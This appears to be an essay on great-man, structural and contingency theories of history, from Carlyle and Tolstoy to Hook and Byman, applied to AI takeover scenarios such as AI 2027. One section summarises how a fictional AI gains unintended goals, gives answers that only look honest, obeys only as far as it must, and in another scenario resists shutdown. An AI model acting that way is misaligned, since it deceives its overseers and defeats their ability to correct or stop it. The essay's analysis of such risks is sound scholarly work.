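# Great-man and structural theories of history applied to AI takeover scenarios

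## The dispute over individuals and impersonal forces in history

Since the middle of the nineteenth century, historians and philosophers have disagreed about what determines the course of history. Great-man theory explains it largely by the qualities and choices of exceptional individuals. Structuralists attribute its main course to impersonal forces such as economics, institutions, technology and the behaviour of large numbers of people. Others stress contingency. An outcome is contingent to the extent that it would have changed if small events or choices had gone differently, as they easily could have.

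The dispute is relevant to AI takeover scenarios, a recent kind of story that describes in detail how AI systems, or people using them, could gain lasting control over humanity. In *AI 2027* (2025), a widely read example by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using an AI system that the company's safety researchers distrust. In that version, AI eventually kills almost everyone. If two members had switched sides, the vote would have gone the other way, and in the alternative ending humanity survives. This is believable only if the outcome was still undecided when the committee met and the vote determined it. The author may also think that ten other people in the same positions would have voted differently, but a historian can reject that claim and still accept that the vote was decisive.

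### From the 1840s to the present

Thomas Carlyle gave great-man theory its classic statement in lectures on heroes in 1840. Leo Tolstoy attacked it in the 1860s and Herbert Spencer in the 1870s, both arguing that something larger than the individual shaped history. William James defended Carlyle in 1880. Meanwhile, Marxists were developing an account of history that started from economic life.

In 1943 the American philosopher Sidney Hook published *The Hero in History*, a more guarded case for the individual. Isaiah Berlin's lecture on historical inevitability followed in 1953, and Karl Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957. Berlin and Popper both objected to the idea that history had to turn out as it did. Their objection is part of the case for contingency, and neither was trying to revive Carlyle's theory of heroes.

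Structuralists have mostly prevailed among political scientists. In *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, Fred Greenstein (1967) observed that undergraduates readily explain politics by the psychology of politicians until their training teaches them to think in impersonal categories. In a 2001 article on international relations, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *People Do Matter*, Daniel Byman and Kenneth Pollack were still objecting to the neglect of leaders. After Nelson Mandela's death in 2013, Joshua Tucker argued that leaders matter less than people commonly assume, and pointed to the economic and social factors behind democratisation in countries like South Africa. Stephen Dyson, another political scientist, responded to him.

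Dyson explains why his fellow political scientists give little weight to individuals. They want general theories, and the more cases of democratisation a theory has to cover, the less any one leader, such as Mandela, can matter in it. Leaders are also harder to measure than economies. These are good reasons to leave individuals out of a general theory, but weaker reasons to leave them out of an account of a single event, and an AI takeover, if it ever happened, would probably happen only once.

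### Two questions in one

Greenstein split the question of whether individuals matter into two. An action is dispensable if the outcome would have been the same without it. An actor is dispensable if another person in the same position would have acted the same way. Both definitions contain a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. As the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argues in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning*, without counterfactuals one cannot understand what it means for a person or an event to make a difference.

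A head teacher cancels a school trip because of a storm forecast. The road floods that evening, and the pupils are safe at home. Did she keep them off the flooded road?

Suppose first that the forecast was doubtful and the coach was waiting. The head, a cautious woman, cancelled the trip, but her deputy would have let it go ahead in her place. Then neither the action nor the actor is dispensable, because the pupils would have been stuck on the road if the trip had not been cancelled, and it would not have been cancelled without this particular head.

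Now suppose the forecasters had issued their most severe warning, and the school's rules require whoever is in charge to cancel in that case. The cancellation is still indispensable, because it keeps the pupils off the road. But the deputy, or anyone else who follows the rules, would also have cancelled, so it hardly matters who makes the decision.

An actor can be indispensable to an action that is itself dispensable. This would be true in the earlier example of the doubtful forecast if the coach company had decided that morning to keep its vehicles in the depot. The bolder deputy would still have acted differently from the cautious head, but the pupils would have stayed at home either way.

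Given the severe warning, the rule and the coaches in the depot, the outcome would have been the same if someone else had been head or if the head had forgotten to decide.

Great-man theory depends on there being many cases like the one with the doubtful forecast and the waiting coach. A structuralist can dispute such a case by replying that anyone would have done the same, or that the result would have happened anyway. Testing the first reply means comparing the people who might have held the post, while testing the second means finding out what else was pushing towards the same result, as the coach company was.

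Greenstein pointed out in a note that, strictly speaking, it is the actor's personal characteristics that are dispensable, since somebody has to be head teacher. In an earlier draft he had written "substitutability", and he still recommended that word for rough reasoning, in which one imagines how "other available actors" would have performed. Because those actors must be available, the head should be compared with her deputy, whom the same school hired and trained, rather than with a passer-by. The deputy may be much more like her, so the head may look less remarkable in that comparison.

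How much an individual seems to matter also depends on when one looks. Greenstein warned that a skilled actor can reshape the environment, so anyone who takes the environment at a single moment as given will underestimate individuals. If the head wrote the storm rule herself five years earlier, against the wishes of her staff, she looks replaceable on the day of the storm only because of a rule that another head would not have written.

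A claim that a decision mattered also needs to specify the outcome. Once the coaches are in the depot, the pupils will be safe whatever the head decides, but the decision may still affect whom the parents blame for the lost day. Many disputes about whether a leader "changed history" arise because one side describes the outcome broadly and the other describes it in detail.

Dyson, following Greenstein, expects individuals to matter mainly in ambiguous situations that offer several reasonable options, where different leaders will often choose differently. They matter less in routine business, where leaders act as interchangeable functionaries, and in emergencies, because when the room is on fire (Robert Jervis's phrase) everybody runs. This is plausible, but as Greenstein saw, one cannot show that a situation was open to reshaping simply by pointing out that someone reshaped it. Without other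 evidence that the situation was open, the argument is circular.

### Structuralism without determinism

Structuralism is separate from determinism, the view that everything had to happen as it did, though people often take structuralists to be claiming this. Jeroen Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, a study of how historians explain science, defines determinism as the belief that any state of reality is compatible with only one state at a later time. He argues that whether history was bound to end up roughly where it did is almost completely independent of determinism and depends on whether the paths history might have taken converge or diverge.

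Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, defines an outcome as more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, and more necessary the less sensitive it is. Contingency in this sense comes in degrees and is not the same as chance. Suppose two histories start one unit apart, and a fixed law doubles the gap every year. After ten years they are 1,024 units apart. If the law halves the gap instead, less than a thousandth of a unit is left after ten years. Neither law involves any randomness, but the outcome is far more contingent under the first.

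Bouterse's example is the attempt on the life of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. The fact that someone tried to kill him is compatible with both his death and his survival. Someone who believes that the laws of nature fixed every detail of that day can still meaningfully say that he could have lived and the First World War might not have happened. They mean that a history almost indistinguishable from the real one up to that point would have gone very differently. A determinist can also believe that the war would have come in those similar histories, so determinism does not settle whether the war depended on the assassination. Alternatives must be consistent with what historians know about the time and place. This rules out Caesar wearing a watch, though no law of physics forbids it.

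An insurer can predict fairly well how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a structuralist can accept that luck determined who invented something, in which city and in what year, while denying that luck had much to do with whether it was invented at all.

Believing in contingency also does not require believing in heroes. The two are easy to confuse because "contingency" has several meanings. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* records scholars using it for chance, for unpredictability and for the free choices of agents. Dyson mentions that if the bullet that killed John F. Kennedy had gone a few inches to one side, Kennedy would have managed the war in Vietnam. For this to matter, Kennedy only had to differ from Lyndon Johnson in some way that affected the war, even if he was not a great man. A storm that scatters a fleet can also change events,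 without any difference between leaders.

An outcome can have impersonal causes and still be contingent. Bouterse discusses Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's history of the quarrel between Robert Boyle and Thomas Hobbes over experimental science in seventeenth-century England. Shapin and Schaffer explain Boyle's victory by his allies and the politics of the Restoration, not by his genius. They think it followed naturally from those circumstances but was not inevitable, because the political order might have been different. Most structuralists do expect history to converge on the large scale, but this is an additional claim. Showing that social forces produced an outcome does not show that it would also have come about under different circumstances.

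The future can also become less open over time, so whether it is open depends on the date in question. On the contingent view of science that Bouterse describes, the science of 2065 was much more settled in 2015 than in 1915, because many possible paths had closed by then.

### AI takeover scenarios

In these stories, a misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one way this could happen. The fictional company OpenBrain writes down how its system, Agent-4, should behave, but most of the training teaches it to succeed at difficult tasks, and only a small part teaches it to be honest. Outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with whatever goals did best in training and follows its other instructions only as far as it must,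 as some chief executives do with regulations.

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Superintelligence and misalignment together produce the takeover. People overseeing a misaligned system have a fair chance of noticing and fixing the fault if the system is weaker than they are, but they may be unable to do either if it is superintelligent. In the version that ends in extinction, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

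Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario because they thought very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence, and they hoped to start a conversation about it. They began from the present and asked what would happen next, one period at a time, and they discarded the result and started again many times. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, says it hopes the events will not happen. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* is more of a planning tool, meant to let policymakers test their policies against a range of futures. Other writing is openly meant to change the future. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay calling for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that developing superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

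An appeal of that kind makes sense only if the outcome depends on someone acting, but that person need not be irreplaceable. If the pressure were strong enough that any two governments would sign the agreement, the signatories would be as replaceable as the head teacher under a severe storm warning.

Scenario writers usually show that the future is open by including a branch point, where the story divides into different endings. In *AI 2027* this is the committee's vote. Its writers finished the disastrous ending first, then wrote another from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to depict something more hopeful. According to the AI Futures Project's own summary, the hopeful ending still leaves a small group of company and government officials with power over the fate of humanity. It was also harder to write, because the writers had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation.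 That difficulty is only weak evidence, but it suggests that the circumstances in the story already favored disaster before the committee voted.

A scenario can branch on a decision while keeping the circumstances the same, or it can change the circumstances themselves. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company no longer dominates the American race but has two strong competitors only a month behind it, and its AI resists being shut down. The closer race is the kind of change a structuralist would ask for, because people can be as wise or reckless as before and still have less time to stop.

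## The case that exceptional individuals make history

### Carlyle's heroes

Carlyle, a Scottish essayist, gave six lectures on heroes in London and published them in 1841 as *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*. In them, he called the history of human achievement "at bottom the History of the Great Men who have worked here".

Carlyle's heroes include Odin, who he believed was a real man behind the Norse god, as well as Muhammad, Dante, Shakespeare, Luther, Samuel Johnson, Cromwell and Napoleon. Several never ruled anything. Carlyle considered them heroes because they saw past convention to how things really are, believed what they saw with complete sincerity, and attracted followers. He thought the world a hero grew up in determined whether he became a prophet, a poet or a king, but not whether he had this insight.

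Carlyle also thought that everything people have accomplished is the outward result of thoughts that great men had first. On this view, a church or a parliament starts as one man's conviction, which others come to share and gradually turn into habits, laws and offices. His boldest example is Martin Luther's refusal to take back his criticisms of the Church before the Holy Roman Emperor at Worms in 1521. Carlyle traced English Puritanism, Parliament, the Americas and the French Revolution to that moment, and said that all of it would have been otherwise if Luther had acted differently. He hardly argues for this very large claim. Huldrych Zwingli was already preaching in Zurich, and some kind of Reformation might have gone ahead without Luther.

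Much of the argument rests on Carlyle's belief that God sends great men into the world and that falsehood cannot last in a universe God made. He therefore inferred Muhammad's sincerity from the twelve centuries that Islam had endured, saying that a false man cannot even build a brick house. Without that belief, an institution's long life is weak evidence about its founder, since institutions also last because they suit the powerful or because nobody can agree on a replacement.

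Carlyle's reply to his critics holds up better. They said the age had produced the great man. Carlyle answered that many ages had badly needed a great man and had gone to ruin because none came. He compared such an age to dry fuel waiting for lightning from heaven. His point that a need does not guarantee someone will meet it doesn't depend on believing that heaven sends great men. A century later, Hook (1943), in *The Hero in History*, made the same objection to Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, who thought a great social need would always produce the man to deal with it.

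### William James's Darwinian version

In 1880 the American philosopher William James put forward a stronger version of the theory, based on biology rather than Providence. *Great Men and their Environment* asks why communities change from one generation to the next, so that the England of Queen Anne differed so much from the England of Elizabeth. James attributed the change to the accumulated influence of individuals, through their examples, initiatives and decisions. Herbert Spencer had argued that a society must make its great men before they can remake it, so the real causes of change lie in the society. James thought Spencer had confused two kinds of cause that Darwin had separated.

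Some evolutionists before Darwin believed that tall trees gave the giraffe its long neck by making it stretch, and also that the trees kept the long-necked giraffe alive. Darwin kept only the second idea. Processes inside the body, about which he knew almost nothing, cause animals to differ at birth, and the environment then preserves some of them and destroys others. Darwin called the differences accidental, meaning that their causes have nothing to do with the trees.

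James applied this to people. The same parents in the same home may have one child who is a genius and another who is a dunce, so social conditions cannot directly cause the difference. A student of society should therefore take geniuses as given, as Darwin took variations. Society then adopts some of these people and ignores or crushes others. That alone would be a theory of who becomes famous. James made it a theory of history by adding that a society changes when it adopts someone, much as the plants and animals of New Zealand changed after the European rabbit arrived. The changed society then selects differently in the next generation.

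Each choice also closes off others. James compared a nation to a young man who takes a job in a counting-house when he might have entered the ministry, and who after some years can no longer imagine the other career. He accepted that not everyone suits every era. He thought John Stuart Mill would have died unknown in the tenth century, and that Peter the Hermit, who preached the First Crusade, would have ended up in an asylum in the nineteenth. But James believed that when a genius does not fit his time, it is usually because an earlier genius has already pulled the community in another direction. He therefore attributed even the constraints on individuals largely to other individuals.

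James answers Spencer by denying that social conditions are enough to produce a great man, as Spencer's argument requires, though the man may have been able to do nothing without them. He compared these conditions to broken eggs, which an omelette requires but which do not always become one. He asked whether Spencer believed that social pressures had converged on Stratford-upon-Avon in April 1564 so that a Shakespeare had to be born there, and whether another local mother would have had to produce a duplicate if the baby had died of cholera.

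James also thought that explaining a change by "the aggregate of conditions", as Spencer did, distracts people from causes they can act on. He compared it to blaming a dinner for thirteen when one of the guests slips on an icy doorstep months later and dies. The dinner was part of the whole past of the universe that led to the fall, but someone who broods on it will not think to put ashes on the ice, and the next visitor may slip too. James believed in free will, but his argument did not rely on it. He compared the causes of genius to a pebble on a crest of the Rocky Mountains that sends one raindrop towards the Atlantic and its neighbour towards the Pacific.

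James thought a science of society could predict only what would happen if a certain sort of person appeared. An observer might have foreseen that Italy and Germany would each unite once someone got the process started. Nobody could have foreseen that each would do so under a dominant state rather than as a federation, because that depended on Bismarck, Cavour and Napoleon III all holding power at the same moment. A structuralist might readily accept that individuals determined the form of unification, if its success was predictable once begun.

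The comparison with Darwin also supports less than James wanted. If a biologist grows billions of bacteria in the presence of an antibiotic, resistant ones will very often take over, although nobody can tell in advance which cell will mutate. Where variations are plentiful and selection is strong, the result can be predictable even though each variation is an accident. So it matters a great deal how many suitable people are available when a society needs one, and James was inconsistent about this. He wrote that occasional great men appear everywhere, but also that Sardinia and Corsica had stagnated for thirty centuries because nobody with enough patriotism and ability had been born there. His only evidence that such people were lacking was the stagnation itself. Corsica is also a poor example, because Pasquale Paoli led a self-governing republic there from 1755 until a French army conquered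 it in 1769, the year Napoleon was born on the island.

### Hook's test, and Lenin in 1917

James's account covers both geniuses and people "whose accidental position of authority was so critical" that they changed their society. Hook gave the two groups separate names. An eventful person is anyone whose action greatly changes the course of events. An event-making person does this through outstanding intelligence, will or character rather than an accident of position. The boy in the story who saves a Dutch town by putting his finger in the dike is eventful, because any passing child could have done it. A review of Hook's book in The Spectator (1945) gave the Roman emperor Constantine as another example. His conversion to Christianity mattered enormously because of his office, but he lacked the moral stature or vision of a hero.

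Hook's test for telling an eventful person from an event-making one is to imagine someone of ordinary ability in the same place. If that person would probably have produced the same result, the real one was merely eventful. Hook added that an event-making person helps to create the choice they face, and then makes the option they choose more likely to succeed. In *AI 2027*, two committee members who switched sides would have been eventful at most, because changing a vote takes no exceptional ability.

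Hook's distinction overlaps with Greenstein's but is not the same. The cautious head teacher was hard to replace but not exceptional. Many leaders may be like her, and Hook's emphasis on outstanding ability makes them easy to overlook.

Hook's main example of an event-making person is Vladimir Lenin. Hook thought the February revolution of 1917, which ended the Russian monarchy, was inevitable, but not the October revolution, in which Lenin's Bolshevik party took power. When Lenin returned from exile in April, the leading Bolsheviks in Petrograd were giving conditional support to the new Provisional Government. Lenin rejected any support for it, and within weeks he had persuaded most of the party to agree. He went into hiding in July and from there pressed his colleagues to organise an armed rising. The party's Central Committee voted ten to two for one in October.

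Hook argued that the party was following the wrong course until Lenin arrived, that no other Bolshevik could have corrected it, and that without the party there would have been no October Revolution. He credited Lenin's sense of timing, tenacity and extraordinary self-confidence. Leon Trotsky, who organised the rising with Lenin, also conceded that it would have been impossible without him, an admission that The New York Review of Books calls "un-Marxist". In *The History of the Russian Revolution*, Trotsky listed Lenin's brain among the places where the revolution took shape, along with the factories, the barracks and the villages.

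The main objection is that Lenin was a product of the forces Hook set him against. *The Philosophy of History and Necessity* (A.A.B., 1943), a furious Marxist review of Hook's book, traced each of Lenin's traits to Russian history. Lenin treated revolution as a profession because three generations of Russians had already done so. He insisted on a disciplined party because Russians had tried every other kind and failed. He was also less of a prime mover than Hook supposed. Shortly before the monarchy fell, Lenin doubted that he would live to see the revolution, and the workers of Petrograd proved him wrong.

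Trotsky called Lenin a product of the whole Russian past. Sidney Hook replied that the same past would have explained a Bolshevik failure equally well if Lenin had been absent. Hook's reply is a good one, because Lev Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev shared Lenin's party and revolutionary tradition but cast the only two votes against the rising. If Russian history produced all three men, it cannot fully explain why the party followed Lenin and not the other two.

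A.A.B. is more convincing about what would have happened instead. Hook thought that without October, Russia would in all likelihood have become a constitutional republic. He also suggested that the Depression would probably have come later, that fascism would have remained confined to small sects, and that the Second World War might not have happened. A.A.B. pointed out that Russia's liberals had never produced an effective leader. Sergei Witte, the ablest reforming minister of the period, lost his post whenever he threatened the court or the landowners, and in seven months of 1917 the moderate socialists had carried out none of the measures Hook expected of them. Lenin may well have been necessary for the Bolshevik seizure of power, but it does not follow that a stable democracy would otherwise have emerged, and Hook's case grows weaker with each further event he attributes to Lenin.

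Weekly Worker's *A hundred years is enough* also questions the story itself. It treats the picture of Lenin battling Kamenev and most of the other Bolshevik leaders as part of a Lenin cult, and traces this version to Trotsky. If the party was closer to Lenin's position in April than Trotsky claimed, it needed less persuading, and another leader might have managed it. Hook's conclusion then depends heavily on the account of Trotsky, who had his own quarrel with Kamenev and Zinoviev.

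### When leaders matter most

Byman and Pollack (2001) revived the case for individuals in the study of international relations with *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, which begins with the Seven Years' War. At the end of 1761, Frederick the Great of Prussia was close to defeat. Empress Elizabeth of Russia, one of his chief enemies, died in January 1762, and her successor, Peter III, idolised Frederick. Peter made peace and handed back the land Russian troops had conquered. Prussia survived, and a century later it united Germany.

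Byman and Pollack then discuss Napoleon, Hitler and Ayatollah Khomeini, and compare Bismarck with Kaiser Wilhelm II and Saddam Hussein with Hafez al-Assad of Syria. The comparisons are more useful than the studies of single leaders because they hold some circumstances constant. Bismarck and Wilhelm, for example, governed the same country with the same neighbours. Bismarck kept France isolated. After Wilhelm dismissed him in 1890, Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse, and by 1907 it faced France, Russia and Britain together. This suggests that the change of leader mattered, but Germany had also become much stronger, and its neighbours might have united against it under any chancellor.

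Byman and Pollack name three conditions under which individuals matter more: when power is concentrated in one leader, when the pressures from other states, domestic politics and the bureaucracy conflict or are unclear, and when circumstances are changing quickly. The first is the easiest to apply, because one can usually find out in advance who commands the army and who can overrule whom. It is harder to tell in advance whether circumstances are changing quickly, and a historian who decides this only afterwards is making the circular argument that Greenstein warned about.

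A structuralist could accept all three conditions and add that they are themselves structural. Russia's system of government let Peter end a war out of admiration for Frederick. He could not have done the same as king of Great Britain, where he would have needed the agreement of ministers and a parliament. But leaders sometimes build the structure too. Napoleon and Hitler both ended with far more power than they started with.

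### Choosing heroes after the fact

Nearly all the examples in this literature are famous people. *Trump, Putin, and the return of the "great man" theory*, McDermott's recent argument for studying leaders' minds instead of systems, starts from the two presidents in its title. This is a problem because a historian who starts with the winners and looks for their qualities will find great men even if quality makes no difference. If 1,024 generals of identical ability each fought ten battles, and a coin toss decided every battle, on average one general would win all ten. His biographers would credit his record to boldness and judgement, and they would not write about the equally bold generals who lost.

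For the same reason, fame is poor evidence of how much someone influenced events. People become famous because they were in prominent positions when something large happened, and the same traits are judged differently after a failure. If the Petrograd garrison had put down the October rising, historians might now describe Lenin's tenacity as fanaticism.

One remedy is to follow a single talented person through good times and bad. Davidson (2004), in *Isaac Deutscher*, describes how Deutscher, Trotsky's biographer, did this with Trotsky's public speaking. In 1917 Trotsky held huge crowds at the Cirque Moderne in Petrograd. In 1932, in exile, he gave his last public speech, to Danish students whose politics he opposed. He spoke as well as ever, but the speech could have little effect. This is harder to reconcile with Carlyle than with James, who expected societies to adopt a man at one time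 and reject him at another.

Another remedy is to choose the events first and then check whether a great individual was involved. In *The Role of Great Men in History*, a discussion with Isaiah Berlin, Bertrand Russell and Lord Hailsham, one speaker named the fall of the Roman Empire as a very great event with no great men on either side. A fair sample would have to include many such events, which books about heroes leave out.

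The best reply is that hindsight misleads structuralists too. Byman and Pollack quote the military historian Christopher Duffy as saying that if Empress Elizabeth of Russia had lived a few weeks longer, historians would by now have explained convincingly why Prussia's collapse was inevitable. Once the outcome is known, historians can always find economic and geographical causes for it. Both sides need cases in which the leader changed for reasons unrelated to how events were going, while the circumstances stayed the same. Sudden deaths in office are the obvious candidates, and economists have since studied many of them.

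When Empress Elizabeth died in January 1762, Russian policy reversed, although the armies, the alliances and the map were the same as in December 1761. The reversal is strong evidence that it mattered who ruled Russia, but poor evidence that great men make history. Frederick's skill had kept Prussia in the war long enough to be rescued, but his rescuer was Peter III, whom almost nobody has called great and who lost his throne after six months. Peter's wife Catherine, who replaced him, did not restart the war. Russia might therefore have made peace under her too, perhaps on terms less generous to Prussia. In that case, Elizabeth's determination to go on fighting would have been harder to find in another ruler than Peter's admiration for Frederick.

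## The case that impersonal forces make history

The death of Empress Elizabeth could end a war only because Russia let one person decide whether to fight. Structuralists start from facts like this, but they disagree about how impersonal forces shape history, and a reader can accept one of their arguments while rejecting the rest. Herbert Spencer focused on what a society must supply before a great man can do anything. Leo Tolstoy focused on the multitudes who carry out orders, and Georgi Plekhanov on the people who could have taken the great man's place. Fernand Braudel thought that leaders come and go too quickly to change what matters most.

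### Spencer and the detonating powder

In *The Study of Sociology* (1873), Spencer wanted to show that a science of society was possible, so he had to answer great-man theory. He thought the theory appealed to people for the same reason gossip does, because they could enjoy stories about remarkable people while feeling that they were learning how civilisation works. He also thought the theory seemed clear only until someone asked where great men come from.

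Spencer asked where great men come from. If their origin is supernatural, the historian is back to saying that God directs events. If it is natural, the great man is a product of his society's past, as are its language, institutions and knowledge. "Before he can re-make his society, his society must make him," Spencer wrote. James later attacked this argument.

Spencer supported this step partly with false, racist claims about which peoples could produce a Newton or a Beethoven, but he also had an argument that does not need them. Even if great men appeared at random, he argued, they would be powerless without what other people had built up. James Watt could not have made his steam engine in a tribe without iron, or in England before there were lathes. Helmuth von Moltke, the general who had just led Prussia to victory over France, needed a nation of some forty million to supply him with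 strong and obedient soldiers. Spencer compared the admirers of great men to someone who marvels at the grain of detonating powder that fires a cannon and sinks a ship, without mentioning the main charge, the shell or the cannon.

Spencer's argument refutes the idea that a great man achieves anything alone, but it does not show that the same society would have gone the same way without him. James replied that conditions can be necessary without being sufficient. Spencer's reasoning would also rule out social conditions as real causes, since they have earlier causes just as the great man does. His comparison of a leader to a grain of powder has a further problem. Swapping one grain for another does not change which ship the gunner hits, but swapping the person who chooses the target could. Spencer never established that a leader is more like the grain than like that person.

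He conceded that the capable leader really was all-important in early societies, which did little but fight each other. As war stopped being the business of every man, he thought, new institutions and habits grew up "without the thought of any king or legislator". On this view, individuals should matter less and less as societies become more complex. The twentieth century fits that badly, because industrial societies gave Hitler and Stalin railways, files and police forces that tribal chiefs lacked.

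The historian James Anthony Froude thought that free choice made a science of society impossible. Spencer answered that a man crossing the street will get out of the way of an oncoming carriage in 999 cases out of 1,000, and that in a large population the few people with odd motives disappear among the many with ordinary ones. The arithmetic supports him if people decide independently. If 10,000 people each toss a coin to decide whether to go left or right, the share going left will be within one percentage point of half about 95 times in 100. If one person tosses and the other 9,999 follow, everyone goes the same way. Averages are therefore a good guide to marriages and prices, which depend on many separate decisions, but a poor guide to what an emperor will do. A structuralist also has to explain why so many people follow one person's decision.

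### Tolstoy on Napoleon's orders

Tolstoy took up that problem in *War and Peace*, finished in 1869, using Napoleon's invasion of Russia as his main example. *Tolstoy's Integration Metaphor from War and Peace* (Ahearn, 2005) outlines the campaign. In June 1812 Napoleon crossed the river Niemen with about half a million men, hoping to crush the Russian army quickly. The Russians retreated, destroying crops and villages as they went. Napoleon reached Moscow in September, waited more than a month for a surrender that never came, and then had to retreat along the road the armies had already stripped. By the end, fewer than 30,000 of his troops were alive and fit to fight. The Russians had lost about a quarter of a million men.

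Historians said that all this happened because Napoleon decided to invade. Tolstoy thought they were making the same mistake as the ancient Greeks who puzzled over Achilles and the tortoise. Achilles runs ten times as fast as the tortoise and gives it a start of 100 metres. When he has run the 100 metres, the tortoise is 10 metres ahead. When he has run those, it is 1 metre ahead, and so on without end, so it seems that he can never catch it. But 100 + 10 + 1 + 0.1 and all the later terms add up to 111 and one-ninth metres, which is where he draws level. The puzzle comes from chopping a continuous movement into separate steps. Mathematicians solved it, and much harder problems of motion, by learning to add up infinitely many quantities that become infinitely small.

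Tolstoy argued that history is continuous but historians break it into separate pieces. They pick out a revolution or a reign as if it had a beginning, or they treat one man's will as if it were the sum of millions of wills. He thought they could hope to discover history's laws only by taking the tendencies of individual people, which he called the "differential of history", and integrating them, or finding their sum.

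Ahearn points out that Tolstoy never explained how to do the sum, and that it is not even clear what the variables are. In calculus, one may ignore any single infinitely small quantity because it makes no difference to the total, but leaving out a large quantity gives the wrong answer. The comparison therefore assumes that Napoleon's will was one of the small quantities, which is the point in dispute. Tolstoy needed a separate reason to think so.

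Tolstoy's reason, in *War and Peace*, is that nobody can order an invasion all at once. Napoleon had letters sent to Vienna, Berlin and Petersburg one day, and issued decrees to the army or the fleet another. Most of a ruler's orders come to nothing because of obstacles he did not foresee. Afterwards people remember the few that matched what happened and forget the rest, so the orders seem to have caused the event. Tolstoy's simplest example is a group of men hauling a log. Each has an opinion about how to haul it, and the one whose suggestion matches the way it goes appears to have been in command. Similarly, the wave in front of a ship stays ahead of it whichever way the ship turns, so passengers could easily think the wave was leading.

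Tolstoy found evidence for the role of impersonal forces in Napoleon's career. Napoleon spent more time and effort on plans to invade England than on anything else, but he never invaded it. He did invade Russia, which he repeatedly said he wanted as an ally. Tolstoy found more evidence in the battle of Borodino, outside Moscow. Gaddis (2011), in *War, Peace, and Everything*, quotes Tolstoy's description of messengers who galloped up to Napoleon with reports that were already out of date. Napoleon responded with orders that the troops had already carried out or could not carry out. Soldiers ordered to advance ran into gunfire and fled.

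Tolstoy was right that memory is selective, and anyone who studies only the orders that worked will overrate commanders. But his argument needs a comparison with what the army would have done under a different order, and he never made one. The events of 1805 allow such a comparison. In August, Napoleon had an army camped at Boulogne on the Channel coast, ready to cross to England. He gave up the plan and ordered it to the Danube, where Austria was preparing to fight him, and within two months it had forced an Austrian army to surrender at Ulm. The sea and the British navy explain why the soldiers did not go to England, but not why they went to Bavaria, and it is hard to believe that thousands of them would have marched there at the same time without his order. Even at Borodino, the Imperial Guard stayed out of the battle because Napoleon refused to commit it. Tolstoy's argument explains what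 happens during the fighting much better than it explains whether an army is there at all.

Tolstoy also argued from the nature of power, which he defined as the relation between one person's expressed will and other people's execution of it. He pictured an army as a cone. The soldiers at the wide base do all the stabbing and burning but give no orders, while the commander at the tip only gives orders. Since the people who obey physically make the event happen, Tolstoy concluded that nations move through the activity of everyone who takes part.

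Rulers depend on obedience and fall when their soldiers stop obeying, but that does not mean the soldiers share the decision. A man who refused to cross the Niemen in 1812 would have faced punishment, and the rest of the army would have crossed without him. To stop the invasion, tens of thousands of men would have had to refuse together, each without knowing whether the others would. Napoleon's power rested on the participation of half a million people, but only he could have stopped the invasion with a single order.

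### Tolstoy's critics, and the AI race

Many of Tolstoy's first readers thought his theory of history was an embarrassment. Ivan Turgenev called it charlatanism. Isaiah Berlin took it seriously in *The Hedgehog and the Fox*, which makes his criticism more damaging. Berlin divided thinkers into hedgehogs, who relate everything to one central idea, and foxes, who pursue many ends that may be unrelated. He thought Tolstoy was a fox by nature who believed in being a hedgehog. Tolstoy saw how particular every person and moment is, but he wanted a single law to cover them all.

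Tolstoy's expectation that history has laws conflicts with his view of its causes. *Tolstoy's philosophy of history* (2022) quotes Berlin on Tolstoy's contempt for generals and sociologists with scientific theories, which rested on the belief that no theory could fit so many tiny and undiscoverable causes. If that is so, Tolstoy should not have expected laws either. Gaddis thinks that Tolstoy failed to find them and came close to what scientists now call chaos theory. This should worry structuralists who like to quote him, because small differences grow in a chaotic system. Tolstoy showed that history is too complicated for Napoleon to control, but not that it would have turned out the same without him.

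Berlin also accused Tolstoy of adjusting the facts. In the novel, the Russian commander, Mikhail Kutuzov, understands that Napoleon is doomed and avoids battle where he can. The Kirk Center's *The Tolstoy Locomotive* quotes Berlin calling the final glorification of Kutuzov "totally unhistorical". Tolstoy chose which orders fail in his novel, so those failures are not evidence about real commanders.

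*Tolstoy's philosophy of history* proposes that historians can do without general laws and still identify the mechanisms and conditions that made a particular event likely. In 1812, for example, an invading army of half a million was living off land that its enemy had stripped, and such an army will shrink under almost any general. This largely explains why the invasion failed, but it does much less to explain why anyone began it.

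Patrick Collison, the co-founder of the payments company Stripe, is a harsher recent critic. In an essay also called *War and Peace*, he describes the theory as "implausibly maximalist". He accepts that people may overrate heroes, but rejects Tolstoy's claim that Napoleon's influence was "purely external and fictitious". He asks how anyone could derive what happened under Lenin, Hitler, Atatürk and Mao from the general mood of the masses. He adds that Newton's laws allowed people to make specific predictions, whereas Tolstoy leaves his readers subject to forces they cannot know.

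Collison tentatively suggests that AI might be the best modern case for Tolstoy's view of history. Many people said they wanted to avoid a race, but a frantic one was under way in 2025. Those who wanted to pause, or to solve safety first, had little success. The "AI Kutuzovs", who nudge and adjust but do not try to take control, seem so far to have done better. Collison quotes the philosopher Nick Land, who wrote in 1993 that the history of capitalism was an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that had to build itself out of its enemy's resources.

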